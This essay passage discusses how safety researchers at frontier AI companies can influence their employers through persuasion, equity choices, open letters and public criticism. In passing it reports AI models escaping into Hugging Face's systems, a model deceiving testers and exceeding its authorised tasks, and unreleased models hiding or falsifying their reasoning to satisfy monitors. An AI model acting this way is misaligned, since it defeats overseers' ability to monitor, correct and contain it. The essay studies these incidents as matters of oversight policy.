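Shah didn't think the exact share mattered much, because a team can do useful safety work with 0.3%. He objected more strongly to the idea that safety measures could bother nobody. He thought almost every useful measure affects other people's work, if only because the safety team has to keep interrupting them for information. Another reader agreed, and added that engineers in a hurry treat anything that barely works as finished. Anyone who wants to change it has to offer a benefit that outweighs the risk of breaking it.

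Shlegeris replied that Shah was relying too much on his experience of Google, whose systems are unusually complicated. But he accepted that some of the ten would need a degree of hustle and political skill that is rare among safety researchers. Shah doubted that ten people picked at random from the field would have it.

If Shah is right, the ten should look for measures that give colleagues something in return, instead of ones that nobody will notice. An engineer may put up with an extra check if it also finds bugs that would have ruined a week's work. The team also needs at least one member whom the engineers already know and like, and who understands their software well enough to install the check without breaking anything.

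The company could still shut them out. It might stop information from passing between teams, or decide after a few arguments that worried people are too much trouble and stop hiring them. As AI does more of the research, managers might also move the most advanced project to a few trusted staff, and the ten might never hear about it.

### Spending political capital

Colleagues give more weight to an objection from a safety researcher who has been useful to them and has been right before. Each objection uses up some of their goodwill, especially if it delays a release and nothing bad happens.

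Suppose a researcher correctly believes that each of the company's next ten releases has a 10% chance of causing serious harm, and demands a delay every time. On average, nine of the ten will go well, and there is about a one-in-three chance that all of them will. Colleagues will remember a string of false alarms even though the estimate was right. The researcher would do better to give the 10% figure in writing each time and demand a delay only for the release that looks worst. Carlsmith similarly thinks Anthropic should choose carefully when to give warnings, because leading the industry makes its warnings unusually credible.

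Researchers who put off every argument to protect their credibility may also wait too long to use it. If a company will release only two more models before AI takes over most of its research, goodwill saved for the third will be useless. It helps to work out early which decision matters most, such as whether to let AI systems train their successors with little supervision, and to prepare for it.

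Good evidence makes a request easier to grant, because a manager who has seen a model deceive its testers doesn't have to take the researcher's word for it. This is one reason Shlegeris wants the ten to build concrete demonstrations of danger. One reader warned that a careless company might ban that research or stop the team from publishing it. Managers at such a company might also be sceptical of outside research, so the ten may have to repeat an experiment on the company's own model before anyone will act on it.

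### Arguing with AI builders, 2010 to 2012

Early attempts to persuade AI builders mostly went badly. The Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI, had an unusually sympathetic listener in Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI with the broad abilities of a human mind, or AGI). In 2008 the institute and his company, Novamente, provided the first funding for his open-source project, OpenCog. For a while he also had the title of director of research at the institute, but OpenCog was the only work he directed there.

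In an October 2010 essay carried by IEET, a technology think tank, Goertzel attacked what he called the institute's "Scary Idea", the belief that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably wipe out humanity. He agreed that AGI could kill everyone, but he couldn't find a clear written argument that it probably would, so he put one together himself. The first claim in it is that very few possible minds would be friendly to people. The second is that human values are complex and fragile, so a machine with roughly the right values could soon end up with terrible ones. The third is that once an AGI is clever enough, it is fairly likely to improve itself so fast that nobody can stop it. The last is that it will then probably have no respect for our right to exist, unless its designers have proved it safe.

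He found the point about possible minds plausible but doubted the rest. He thought human values were fairly robust and progress towards a very intelligent machine would be gradual. He also doubted anyone could prove a practical AGI safe. He wanted researchers to build simple AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, study how they behaved, and then decide whether to continue or pause.

Goertzel wrote the essay because of how some of the institute's supporters had treated him. When he blogged about his AGI project, they left many comments hoping it would fail. One compared building AGI without being certain it was safe to committing the Holocaust, and others sent him similar messages privately. He answered that, by the same reasoning, anyone who delayed a helpful AGI was killing his grandmother. He already believed extinction was possible and was willing to consider a pause, but the accusations gave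 him a reason to argue against the people who wanted one.

The institute also lacked standing among AI researchers. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Reframing the Problem of AI Progress* said that a typical person would take the group for a doomsday cult, and that it needed "street cred", which it could earn by publishing good AI work. Someone replied that such work would speed up AI, and that the institute should take better arguments to researchers instead. Safety researchers at frontier companies now have the credibility that the institute lacked, and some have earned it by helping to make AI more capable.

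Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, tried a friendlier approach with Goertzel in January 2012. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), he started with what they agreed on, including that AGI was likely this century and might be either a catastrophe or the best thing that ever happened to us. He then said he suspected they disagreed even about how to reason, and asked whether Goertzel rejected logic and probability theory. They were soon arguing about whether science can deal with consciousness and precognition.

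Starting from shared beliefs was sensible, but neither Muehlhauser nor Goertzel could win an argument about the foundations of reasoning, and winning wouldn't have settled what to do about AGI. Muehlhauser might have got further by asking what a toddler-level AI would have to do for Goertzel to stop building more advanced ones, since Goertzel had already said he would decide based on such experiments.

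That June, in *Raising safety-consciousness among AGI researchers* (2012), Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, proposed winning over leading researchers with conversations and introductory papers. The post originally described Moshe Looks, head of an AGI team at Google, as a supporter of the institute. A reader replied that Looks had said in January that he was merely aware of the institute, and Muehlhauser later removed the claim. Another reader asked whether Looks had done anything to make his team's work less dangerous.

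That question is a better test of persuasion than what someone says they believe. Muehlhauser hoped to reach researchers such as Shane Legg, who already feared AI but was still building it at DeepMind.

### What researchers found compelling

In *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling*, Gates and Burns (2022) asked randomly selected authors from three leading machine-learning conferences to read or watch short introductions to AI safety. The 28 who took part rated each one from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

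The participants preferred a series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher. A talk by Vael Gates and a piece by Sam Bowman came next, followed by work from John Schulman and Stuart Russell. The participants tended not to like Ajeya Cotra's essay and liked Carlsmith's even less, though both were popular with people already worried about AI. They wanted technical work by AI researchers, with evidence. They complained about philosophy, speculation and appeals to fear.

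This small pilot study measured whether people liked a text, not whether it changed their minds. Steinhardt says little about extinction in his posts, so a reader could enjoy them and go on working as before. The participants also knew who had written each piece. A commenter suggested swapping the names to find out how much of the preference was for well-known researchers, but Gates and Burns didn't have the money or the access to participants to try it.

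Long conversations may do more than reading. Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, nearly all chosen from conference submissions. Five or six months later, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it led them to do something new at work. They were reporting to the project that had interviewed them, so the true figures may be lower. Of the 55 who discussed working on alignment, 13 were potentially interested, and almost all of those first wanted to learn more, or wanted a specific research question or an incentive to switch.

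Readers of the 2022 study also argued about honesty. One suggested starting with claims that a researcher already accepts and letting the more alarming implications sink in over several months. This frightened another reader, because the method would work just as well for a false conclusion. The first replied that he would be happy to have the method used on him by people who thought AI was safe. Being willing to have your own method used on you is a good test for any persuader, though it is harder to pass if you have to hide where the argument is going. Safety researchers who start with a colleague's practical problem can avoid hiding this by saying at the outset that they also worry about extinction.

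Most colleagues at frontier companies have now heard the general arguments, so discussing a particular decision is likely to achieve more. Before running an experiment, a safety researcher can ask the engineer in charge of a training run what result would make them delay it. If the engineer names one, the experiment has a purpose and the engineer has partly committed to acting on it. If no result would matter, the researcher has saved several weeks' work and can take the question to someone else. People may also be more willing to listen after an accident, such as the escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026, so it helps to have a specific proposal ready.

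### When insiders changed what a company did

OpenAI's superalignment team had respected leaders, a task the company had called important and a public promise of computing power, but it reportedly didn't get the computing power. Chips are always scarce at a frontier company, and a promise covering the next four years can be broken in any quarter when another team wants them. A safety team should therefore ask for a fixed allocation that starts immediately, and for someone outside the team to report whether it arrives.

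The result was better in September 2026, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026), the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

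Jain could point to a standard the company already had. This takes much less influence than persuading managers to adopt one a few weeks before a launch. But a model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, and OpenAI had been badly embarrassed in July. We therefore can't tell from this case whether the safety staff could have stopped a model that customers would have loved. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

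The employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier* shows what staff can do in larger numbers. Within a day, 1,224 frontier company staff had signed it and both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reported that, partly in response to such concerns, both companies had taken steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without permission. But on 28 August, about a month after the letter, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

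The signatories won a public endorsement and may have helped bring about a temporary pause, but they didn't stop OpenAI from building a stronger model. The companies gave up little by endorsing the letter, because the signatories hadn't asked either company to stop first.

### How the job changes your judgement

Capabilities colleagues also influence safety researchers. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, an essay by a researcher about to join a frontier company's safety team, warns newcomers to expect their views to shift towards those of the people they talk to every day, which can happen too slowly to notice. They may also defer too much to senior colleagues and drift towards research that suits the image the company's leaders want to present. The essay says some of this shift may be towards the truth, if the people at the company understand AI better than outsiders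 do.

A reader of the essay agreed that colleagues change employees' minds, but thought employees also change their colleagues' minds a little, and that the overall effect was good. Suppose a newcomer who puts the risk of catastrophe at 30% joins 99 people who put it at 5%, and each year everyone moves a tenth of the way towards the average of the others. After a year, the newcomer's estimate has fallen to 27.5%, and each colleague's has risen by about 0.025 percentage points. The colleagues' combined rise equals the newcomer's fall of 2.5 points, and if this continues, everyone will end up at 5.25%.

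The newcomer is then no longer very worried, and all hundred people are hardly more worried than the 99 were at the start. That is a worse outcome if only strong concern makes people act. The newcomer does better by being more persuasive than average, or by spending time with the few colleagues who make the important decisions. Regular contact with worried people outside the company also slows the newcomer's drift toward their colleagues' views.

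At Anthropic, the drift may have less to do with how dangerous people think AI is. Nolan reports that Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team there, wrote in September that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". A newcomer who defers to senior colleagues could therefore become more frightened of AI, but may also pick up the race argument, because those colleagues have decided to keep building it. Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic say that safety and capability don't inherently conflict, because stronger models usually seem to follow their users' intentions better. This may be true, but nearly everyone at these companies would be better off if it were, so employees should check it more carefully than a claim that would cost them money.

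### Equity

Frontier companies pay their staff partly in equity, meaning shares or rights to shares. Employees usually receive it in stages over several years, which gives them a reason to stay even when they want to leave. It also makes them richer if the company grows. The main concern in the essay on safety jobs is people who decide whether to release a model, because they can directly compromise safety to raise the value of their own shares. A junior researcher's opinion won't move the share price, but the researcher may still find the case for slowing down a little less convincing each time the price goes up.

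According to the essay, this was less of a problem at Google DeepMind and Meta, whose staff can sell their shares on a stock exchange, than at Anthropic and OpenAI, whose staff could rarely sell. Anthropic joined the first group when it went public on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. The price rose 17% on the first day, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026), but fell below $83 within a week, according to Thomas Terrats's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* in Fortune. By 4 December the price was about 45% above the offer price, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*.

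An employee with 10,000 shares therefore had stock worth $830,000 at the offer price and about $1.2 million two weeks later. Once employees are free to sell, they can put the money somewhere that doesn't depend on Anthropic, which makes it easier to leave. Until they sell, they can see each day how much they have gained or lost, and news of a pause could now cost them a year's salary in an afternoon.

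A safety researcher could refuse company equity altogether. This removes one motive for wanting the company to grow, and outsiders may find the researcher's favourable opinions of it easier to believe. It could also make it easier to move later to government or an independent tester.

On the other hand, a researcher who takes the shares and sells them can save enough to resign without worrying about rent, or give the money to safety groups that need it. The company keeps whatever the researcher turns down. A researcher who refuses equity also still has the salary, prestige and friendships, which can influence people just as much. Carlsmith points out that anyone who owns shares in other AI-related companies has a weaker version of the same conflict, and he owns some himself.

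Promising the shares to charity doesn't fully remove the conflict of interest. Someone who plans to fund safety research with Anthropic stock still wants the price to rise, and may be less suspicious of that wish because the motive is generous. For most people, it is probably better to sell as soon as the rules allow, on a schedule fixed in advance. They get savings and don't have to decide every month whether to bet on the company again. Someone who will help decide whether to release models has a stronger reason to refuse equity, because their conflict of interest could affect everybody else.

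### Carlsmith's safeguards

Before Carlsmith went to Anthropic, he agreed written terms on how freely he could write. He also said he would treat it as a strong reason to leave if he couldn't do the public writing he wanted to. He recognised that the terms wouldn't protect him from everything. Colleagues can disapprove of writing without forbidding it, and busy people may stop writing.

He also planned to live so that he could comfortably afford to leave, and to see Anthropic's shares, or those of the whole AI industry, lose their value. He had already published his main views about AI, so he and others can compare his later views with them. He means to keep talking to people who disagree with Anthropic, but he wouldn't promise never to move closer to his colleagues' opinions, since they might be right. If he decides that joining was a mistake, he hopes to admit it and leave. He thinks it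 more likely that he would leave because he could do better work elsewhere.

He also worried that people would take his joining as a sign that Anthropic could be trusted. He wrote publicly that he was more worried about misalignment than he thought most of the company was, and that he would probably push harder for regulation. He doesn't think it's his job to defend Anthropic, or to speak up every time he disagrees with it.

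Carlsmith's arrangements for writing and money are good because they don't depend on his staying objective. An employee with savings can afford to leave regardless of what colleagues have persuaded them of, and anyone can check whether Carlsmith is still publishing. His promise to leave if the job turns out to be a mistake is weaker, because he will have to judge that after years at the company, when the job may have changed how he thinks. A researcher could strengthen such a promise by giving a dated list of reasons for leaving to a friend who neither works at the company nor owns shares in it, and asking that friend to go through the list with them every six months.

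### Working badly in secret

Some people who want to stop AI development think that worried employees should stay in their jobs and secretly do them badly. An employee might drag out a project while assuring managers that a breakthrough is close. Supporters say that an employee can resign publicly only once and may be replaced by someone with fewer scruples, whereas a slow worker can hold the company back for years. One supporter thought it was perfectly legal to be bad at your job, but said they were not a lawyer. Lying to an employer about the state of a project is riskier than doing it badly, and could lead to dismissal or a lawsuit.

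Schindler also secretly sabotaged his own work, and hardly anyone blames him. But he was protecting people from a government that would have killed him for objecting openly. An engineer at a frontier company can object, refuse an assignment or resign, and in most cases the most they risk is losing a very well-paid job.

Secretly doing less work, or doing it badly, would usually delay a company very little. If ten engineers out of a thousand do half their work, the company loses 0.5% of its engineering labour, which is less than two days' worth a year. Someone in a crucial position could do more damage, but colleagues check crucial work more carefully. Bad work may also make a model more dangerous, for example if the neglected code was supposed to keep the model inside its test environment.

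The deception would also do a lot of harm if anyone found out. Managers who had caught one saboteur would have reason to doubt every safety researcher who said that a test needed another month or that a model had failed it. They might limit what safety staff could see, or stop hiring people who worry about extinction. The ten employees in Shlegeris's scenario can work only because their colleagues trust them around the company's systems, and they could lose that trust because of one saboteur at another company.

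Secretly working slowly on purpose is dishonest even if nobody finds out. Colleagues, many of them friends, plan their own work around what the saboteur tells them. Safety researchers who did this would be deceiving their supervisors for reasons they believe are good, which is what they spend much of their time trying to prevent AI systems from doing. They couldn't discuss it with anyone at work, so no colleague could tell them if they had misjudged the danger. One person who suggested sabotage admitted that the saboteur might have to keep the motive secret for life to avoid disgracing the cause.

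Others in the same discussions prefer open refusal, in which an employee tells the team that they won't work on a project because they think it is wrong. One OpenAI researcher says he resolved from his first day not to work on anything harmful, including capabilities, and that it worked out. He had an easygoing manager and was already well known in the field, so a new graduate might have a harder time. A company might not fire someone for refusing, but it can give them little to do and wait for a better excuse to fire them, and the employee will lose influence in the meantime.

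Refusing work is easier to defend when the refusal is limited to a particular task, such as one training run, and the person explains why and keeps doing other useful work. An employee who accepts a large salary but refuses to do anything until the company changes direction is much easier to dismiss as lazy, and colleagues who share that person's fears may feel they are doing that person's work as well as their own.

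## Criticising colleagues and employers in public while employed

A researcher who can't change a decision by arguing inside the company can disagree in public while trying to keep their job. Outsiders and colleagues with similar unspoken doubts then learn that someone close to the work objects to it. But managers may trust the researcher less.

### The case for saying it openly

*Safety researchers should take a public stance* (Bagiński and Buteau, September 2025) is addressed to people who join frontier companies to make AI safer but privately prefer an international ban to the present race. Bagiński and Buteau ask them to say publicly that a saner world would agree not to build AI that could wipe out humanity, at least until somebody knows how to do it safely. By their demanding standard, you haven't spoken out if your colleagues can't tell whether you would prefer a ban.

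Their main argument is about common knowledge, which a group has when everyone knows something and also knows that the others know it. They compare the situation to an assurance game in which hunters can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. Nobody will go after the stag without expecting the others to come, so hunters who all want the stag but never say so will settle for rabbits.

An employee can speak out in public and still do the job. The United States didn't cut its nuclear arsenal alone during the Cold War, but many Americans openly supported cuts that both sides would make and verify. Similarly, Bagiński and Buteau think a safety researcher can keep trying to make the AI race less dangerous while saying publicly that stopping it would be better.

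They also think silence is bad for the researcher. To an outsider, someone who joins a company to make it safer looks the same as someone who joins for the salary and the interesting work, and a public statement that goes against the speaker's own interests helps to tell them apart. A company can also gradually narrow what its employees feel able to do, until someone who joined with an ambitious plan is staying only because a worse person would get the job. Speaking out doesn't prevent this, but it lets other people notice when the employee's position changes.

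Bagiński and Buteau want the statement to use up as little political capital as possible. Without calling anybody insane, employees can tell colleagues that if any company has to win, they hope it is theirs, and that they would welcome governments stopping every company but will compete until that happens. They can also promise not to ask their employer to accept a burden alone unless they would publicly support it for every company. Buteau argues that this is more loyal than the usual internal campaign for safety measures, because a rule for everyone doesn't put the employer at a disadvantage.

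Buteau has tried this argument on many friends at AI companies. In his composite account, the friend accepts the logic but says that colleagues aren't reasonable about the subject and will react badly to anything that sounds like a call to stop. The friend is also afraid of being fired. The colleagues' reaction is a weakness in the suggestion, which depends on them listening to the exact claim, when they may hear only that a teammate wants their project shut down.

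Bagiński and Buteau ask influential employees to press their company for a policy that lets staff speak without retaliation, and to say publicly that the company refused if it does.

### What an employee might lose

Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, gave the fullest reply in the comments. He thought a ban had almost no chance politically and that governments would probably carry it out badly. If he campaigned in public, he would choose a policy that was more likely to happen. He also doubted that alignment is so hard that only a ban could work. He asked readers not to conclude that the companies had corrupted people who stay silent without first considering that those people might simply disagree.

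Nanda expected a public statement to do little good, even if the speaker wanted a ban. It wouldn't matter if nobody noticed it, and if people did, colleagues might resent the trouble it caused and the speaker would lose influence. He worried that senior managers would come to see safety researchers as radical troublemakers and stop listening to them. He thought this had already happened to some extent, after several waves of safety staff left OpenAI and its board tried to remove Sam Altman. He wasn't worried about firings, which would be foolish because they create martyrs. If he is right about how managers react, a statement could also reduce the influence of colleagues who never agreed to it.

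Criticising an employer is particularly difficult in interviews. Nanda explained that large companies let staff they trust to be careful talk to journalists and podcasters, and that communications departments often insist on the right to edit a podcast. Someone who causes an embarrassing headline may not get permission again. He advised listeners to assume that anyone who represents a large company in public isn't fully speaking their mind.

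Nate Soares of MIRI, who had just co-written a book in favour of a global ban, thought this was a bad bargain. He wanted researchers on podcasts about technical work to mention, in a friendly tone, that the whole situation is mad and that it would be better if everyone stopped. Companies justify building dangerous systems partly by pointing to their alignment research, so an audience that hears only hopeful technical talk will assume the scientists approve. If a company barred a researcher from speaking because of such a remark, Soares would want the researcher to contest the first warning and, if the company didn't back down, to leave and say why.

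Nanda replied that the people who handle the press do not decide how to train a model. A cautious media policy is therefore weak evidence of whether a researcher can influence the decisions that matter. This is a good reason not to resign over one warning from the press office. It is less useful to a researcher who has no clear example of influencing those decisions, because they are giving up honesty in public for influence they may not have.

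One commenter, who had signed several open letters in favour of regulation, thought that calling for a pause too early could use up political support that will be more useful later. By then there should be stronger evidence of misalignment, and AI systems may be able to do safety research during the pause. The commenter had signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a pause, but now thought it was a bit premature.

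One of the post's authors answered that saying a joint stop would be better than a race isn't the same as demanding a pause this year. A one-sentence statement from 2023, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, still helps anyone who has to convince a politician that experts take the danger seriously. The same author had heard that some politicians, when told of the experts' concern, ask whether the experts support stopping.

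### How many people it would take

Nanda thought a few more names would change very little. Famous scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton were already warning people, and the heads of the companies were not asking to be shut down. He said he would be "pretty shocked" if more than 50 of the companies' thousands of employees were willing to ask for a shutdown. Even if half of all safety staff did, the other half would disagree, and politicians would see a divided profession.

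Soares accepted that 50 might be hard to reach. But he thought 12 respected people inside one company could change what their colleagues felt able to say, and that the head of the company might eventually be able to say it too. He expected this to be easier than changing minds in government. A politician can dismiss a warning by assuming that people who keep building AI can't really believe it is deadly, but their coworkers know they do.

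A former OpenAI researcher in the thread, who had once agreed with Nanda, explained why so few people might be enough. The researcher thought that hardly anyone in a company acts on their own opinion about what is too risky to say, because nearly everyone is watching everyone else. At OpenAI, the researcher had felt a vague fear of speaking publicly, even at a time when they didn't much care about keeping their job.

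Suppose a company has 100 safety staff. Twelve will speak out whatever happens, 15 more will once ten others have, and another 30 will once 25 have. The remaining 43 disagree and will never speak out. The first 12 prompt the next 15, and those 27 prompt another 30, so 57 people speak out. If only eight had been willing to start, nobody would have followed them. This invented example shows how Soares could be right about a dozen people while Nanda is right that many others would never join.

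Visible events may persuade people more than colleagues who speak out do. Another commenter pointed out that politicians in Washington began to take AI seriously after ChatGPT, which anyone could try. This is stronger evidence that demonstrations change minds than that candour does.

Nanda was more sympathetic to the aim of changing opinion inside a company, but suggested writing an internal memo and sharing it widely instead, or posting the most convincing examples of alarming AI behaviour in popular company channels. Soares agreed that this was probably better for a researcher with no public profile. Few outsiders would notice a statement from a junior employee, but a good memo could reach the people in charge of the next training run.

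The social consequences of speaking out also depend on the employer. In the same thread, a capabilities researcher at Anthropic wrote, with about 70% confidence, that a worldwide moratorium lasting decades would be much better than the present course. The researcher regularly said such things at work and hadn't suffered socially for it, but didn't expect this to be true elsewhere.

Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that it seemed really bad to race towards superintelligence before anyone knows how to stop it killing everyone, and that he wished the world could coordinate not to. Many readers thanked him. Nanda agreed with this statement but thought it was much weaker than what the post had asked for, because even a firm opponent of any government ban could accept it.

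### More than a thousand signatures

Ten months later, far more than 50 people signed a mild statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, which employees of frontier companies published on 28 July 2026. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed the July escape, in which its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The signatories warned that the companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

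The letter's website listed 1,171 signatories on 29 July. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who signed it, later put the total at about 1,337. A copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list from 28 July has 1,134 names, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. That evening, Andrew Trask compared the latest count with staff numbers on LinkedIn and estimated that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Mowshowitz, who quotes Trask's figures, noticed that nobody from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, seemed to have signed.

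Senior people were much more likely to sign than these percentages suggest. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and four of its other co-founders. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, its research chief, Mark Chen, and its head of safety, Saachi Jain, signed too, as did the chief scientist of Meta AI and the head of AI safety at Google.

OpenAI endorsed the letter, saying that AI might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. Anthropic said its own research on self-improving AI pointed to the same need. Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely. They also report that Anthropic had said in June that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing, so the Anthropic staff who signed were supporting something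 close to company policy.

Mowshowitz credits the letter's wording for its many signatures. The letter called for preparation rather than an immediate slowdown. It used the word "pace", which frightens people less than "pause" or "shutdown", and it didn't mention extinction. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, could therefore sign without knowing whether slowing down would ever be necessary. Gao also signed, commenting that the world is in a "deadly race" and has to slow down together to survive. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that the letter helps to establish common knowledge, which is what Bagiński and Buteau had wanted from public statements.

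Nanda signed too, which was consistent with what he had said in 2025. He had doubted that 50 employees would publicly ask for everyone to be shut down, and the people who signed this letter asked for far less. The letter therefore doesn't settle the dispute about whether employees should call for a ban, but it does show that staff at competing companies will sign something together after a frightening accident if the request is modest and their bosses sign too.

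It offers little evidence of what happens to people who defy their bosses. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, almost a quarter, kept their names off the public list. They may have feared their managers, but some may have worried about visas or strangers online.

The website also let signatories add their own comments. By 28 July, 70 had done so, about one in 16. Jeremy Hadfield, a research product manager at Anthropic, wrote in his that the pace of AI puts pressure on companies to cut corners on safety. This option works well for anyone whose views are stronger than the shared text, because their signature adds to the total and their comment shows readers that they wanted more.

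### Hubinger and Marks

In September 2026, two Anthropic employees went well beyond the letter under their own names. One was Evan Hubinger. Replying to Jacob Coxon's resignation, he gave his estimate of the chance of extinction and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but was "not clearly on track" to find a plan for aligning superintelligence.

Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, posted a longer thread in a personal capacity. He wrote that AI could cause human extinction, or something about as bad, within a few years. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) quotes him as saying that companies carry on because of both commercial incentives and the belief that they are racing less responsible developers. He added that many staff "desperately want to slow down", and that he does safety research at Anthropic hoping to make the worst outcomes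 less likely. According to Nolan, he also said that researchers have no reliable way to align AI, only methods that nudge it towards better behaviour.

Employers and their supporters often dismiss a warning from someone who has quit as the complaint of a disgruntled former employee. They couldn't do that here because, as Stanciuc observes, Hubinger was describing the state of work that he was responsible for. Besides giving a probability, he and Marks said what was missing, and Marks said why he stayed. But neither said, in the passages that reporters quoted, that he would support a ban, so they only partly met Bagiński and Buteau's test.

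Neither is known to have lost anything by it. Later in September, Hubinger wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe", and on 24 November Mills (2026) still called him Anthropic's alignment lead in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. This is encouraging, but Anthropic is probably the easiest place to do this. Hubinger was quoting an essay by his own chief executive, who also wanted to slow down, and Soares had already noticed in 2025 that Hubinger could say such things and stay employed. Nanda also worried that managers would quietly stop listening, which wouldn't appear in the news.

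The effect of these posts is hard to separate from everything else that happened that week. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Pachocki had written two days before Coxon resigned that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. Altman and Amodei called for slower development soon afterwards, but it is just as hard to credit Hubinger and Marks for that.

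The government was harder to persuade. On the day Coxon resigned, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that America couldn't pause because China wouldn't. Constantin (2026) reported in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that the Pentagon also rejected the extinction warning. So far this fits Soares's guess that opinion would shift inside the companies before it shifted among policymakers.

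### Criticising another company

Marks had publicly criticised another company before. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without publishing any account of its safety tests, days after the company's chatbot had posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. Marks called the release reckless. Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, wrote that xAI's handling of safety was completely irresponsible. He said he had been reluctant to comment because he worked for a competitor.

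Barak was right to expect suspicion. An employee who criticises a rival may please the boss and help sell the employer's product, so outsiders have good reason to discount the criticism. They can rely on it more if they can check it. In this case, anyone could look for xAI's safety report and find that there wasn't one. Marks also admitted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had problems with their own releases, though he said they at least tested their models and published something about the results.

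In August 2025, xAI published a safety document for Grok 4. The criticism may have helped, but customers and journalists were also asking for one, and the company may have planned to publish it anyway.

Criticising a rival can also strengthen the race argument. If staff at Anthropic keep publicly calling xAI reckless, they give their own company another reason to stay ahead of it. They also make it harder to get xAI to join an agreement on pacing, and such an agreement would be of little use without xAI. A researcher can partly avoid this by asking for a rule that binds both companies and naming a case where their own employer would have broken it.

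### Talking to a reporter without a name

In November 2026, employees of Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios about concerns that few of them would raise openly. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the companies, who said many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely. In internal tests, some of these models had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

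The sources were also much harsher about their employers than the July letter was. Several employees said executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and people who knew the models feared their bosses would choose profit over safety. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might hold back even when doing so is costly. It said it had already delayed pretraining on a recent model to improve security.

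A reporter who hears similar accounts from two dozen people has better evidence than one who hears from a single angry employee. Readers still can't tell how senior the sources were or how many worked at each company, and Mills also spoke to people outside both companies. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, responded that Americans deserve to hear directly from these employees. To testify, they would have to give up the anonymity that made it safe to talk. In the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter, staff asked the companies to protect people who speak out, but two years later many clearly still felt safer staying anonymous.

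### Are the warnings marketing?

Many people suspect, with some reason, that AI companies call their products dangerous as a way of advertising how powerful they are. Nolan wrote in September that both companies were trying to balance safety messages against the need to win over developers and promote themselves before selling shares to the public. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, accused technology companies of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states.

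Coxon denied that the warnings were a stunt. He said executives tone down their language for the press and express more fear in private. That would be strange if they were using fear as marketing, though readers have only his word for what executives say in private.

It helps to ask how likely a promoter would be to make the same statement. Suppose you think a speaker is equally likely to be sincerely worried or promoting the company. If 60% of sincere people and 50% of promoters would say that AI could be dangerous, hearing it should raise your confidence that the speaker is sincere only to about 55%. If 30% of sincere people but only 3% of promoters would say that their employer has no plan for controlling the technology, hearing that instead should raise your confidence to about 91%. The numbers are invented, but Hubinger's remark about Anthropic's lack of a plan is much closer to the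 second statement than to the first.

Sincere warnings can still be useful to a company. A co-author of *Safety researchers should take a public stance* pointed out that people can hear "there are catastrophic risks" as a request for more money or a reason to beat less careful rivals. To prevent these readings, a speaker can add that they would like every company to stop, including their own.

### Choosing a form

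| Form | Credibility | Personal cost | Recorded effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement under one's own name | High if the speaker knows the work and admits something that embarrasses the employer | Potentially high, and one person bears it | Hubinger and Marks got wide coverage and kept their jobs; any effect on policy is hard to separate from other events |
| Joint letter | High for the exact words, because rivals' staff agree on them; low as a guide to stronger views | Low when executives also sign | Two companies endorsed the July letter, which required neither to slow down |
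| Criticism of a rival | Low unless outsiders can check the claim | Usually low at one's own company | xAI published a safety document a month later, for unknown reasons |

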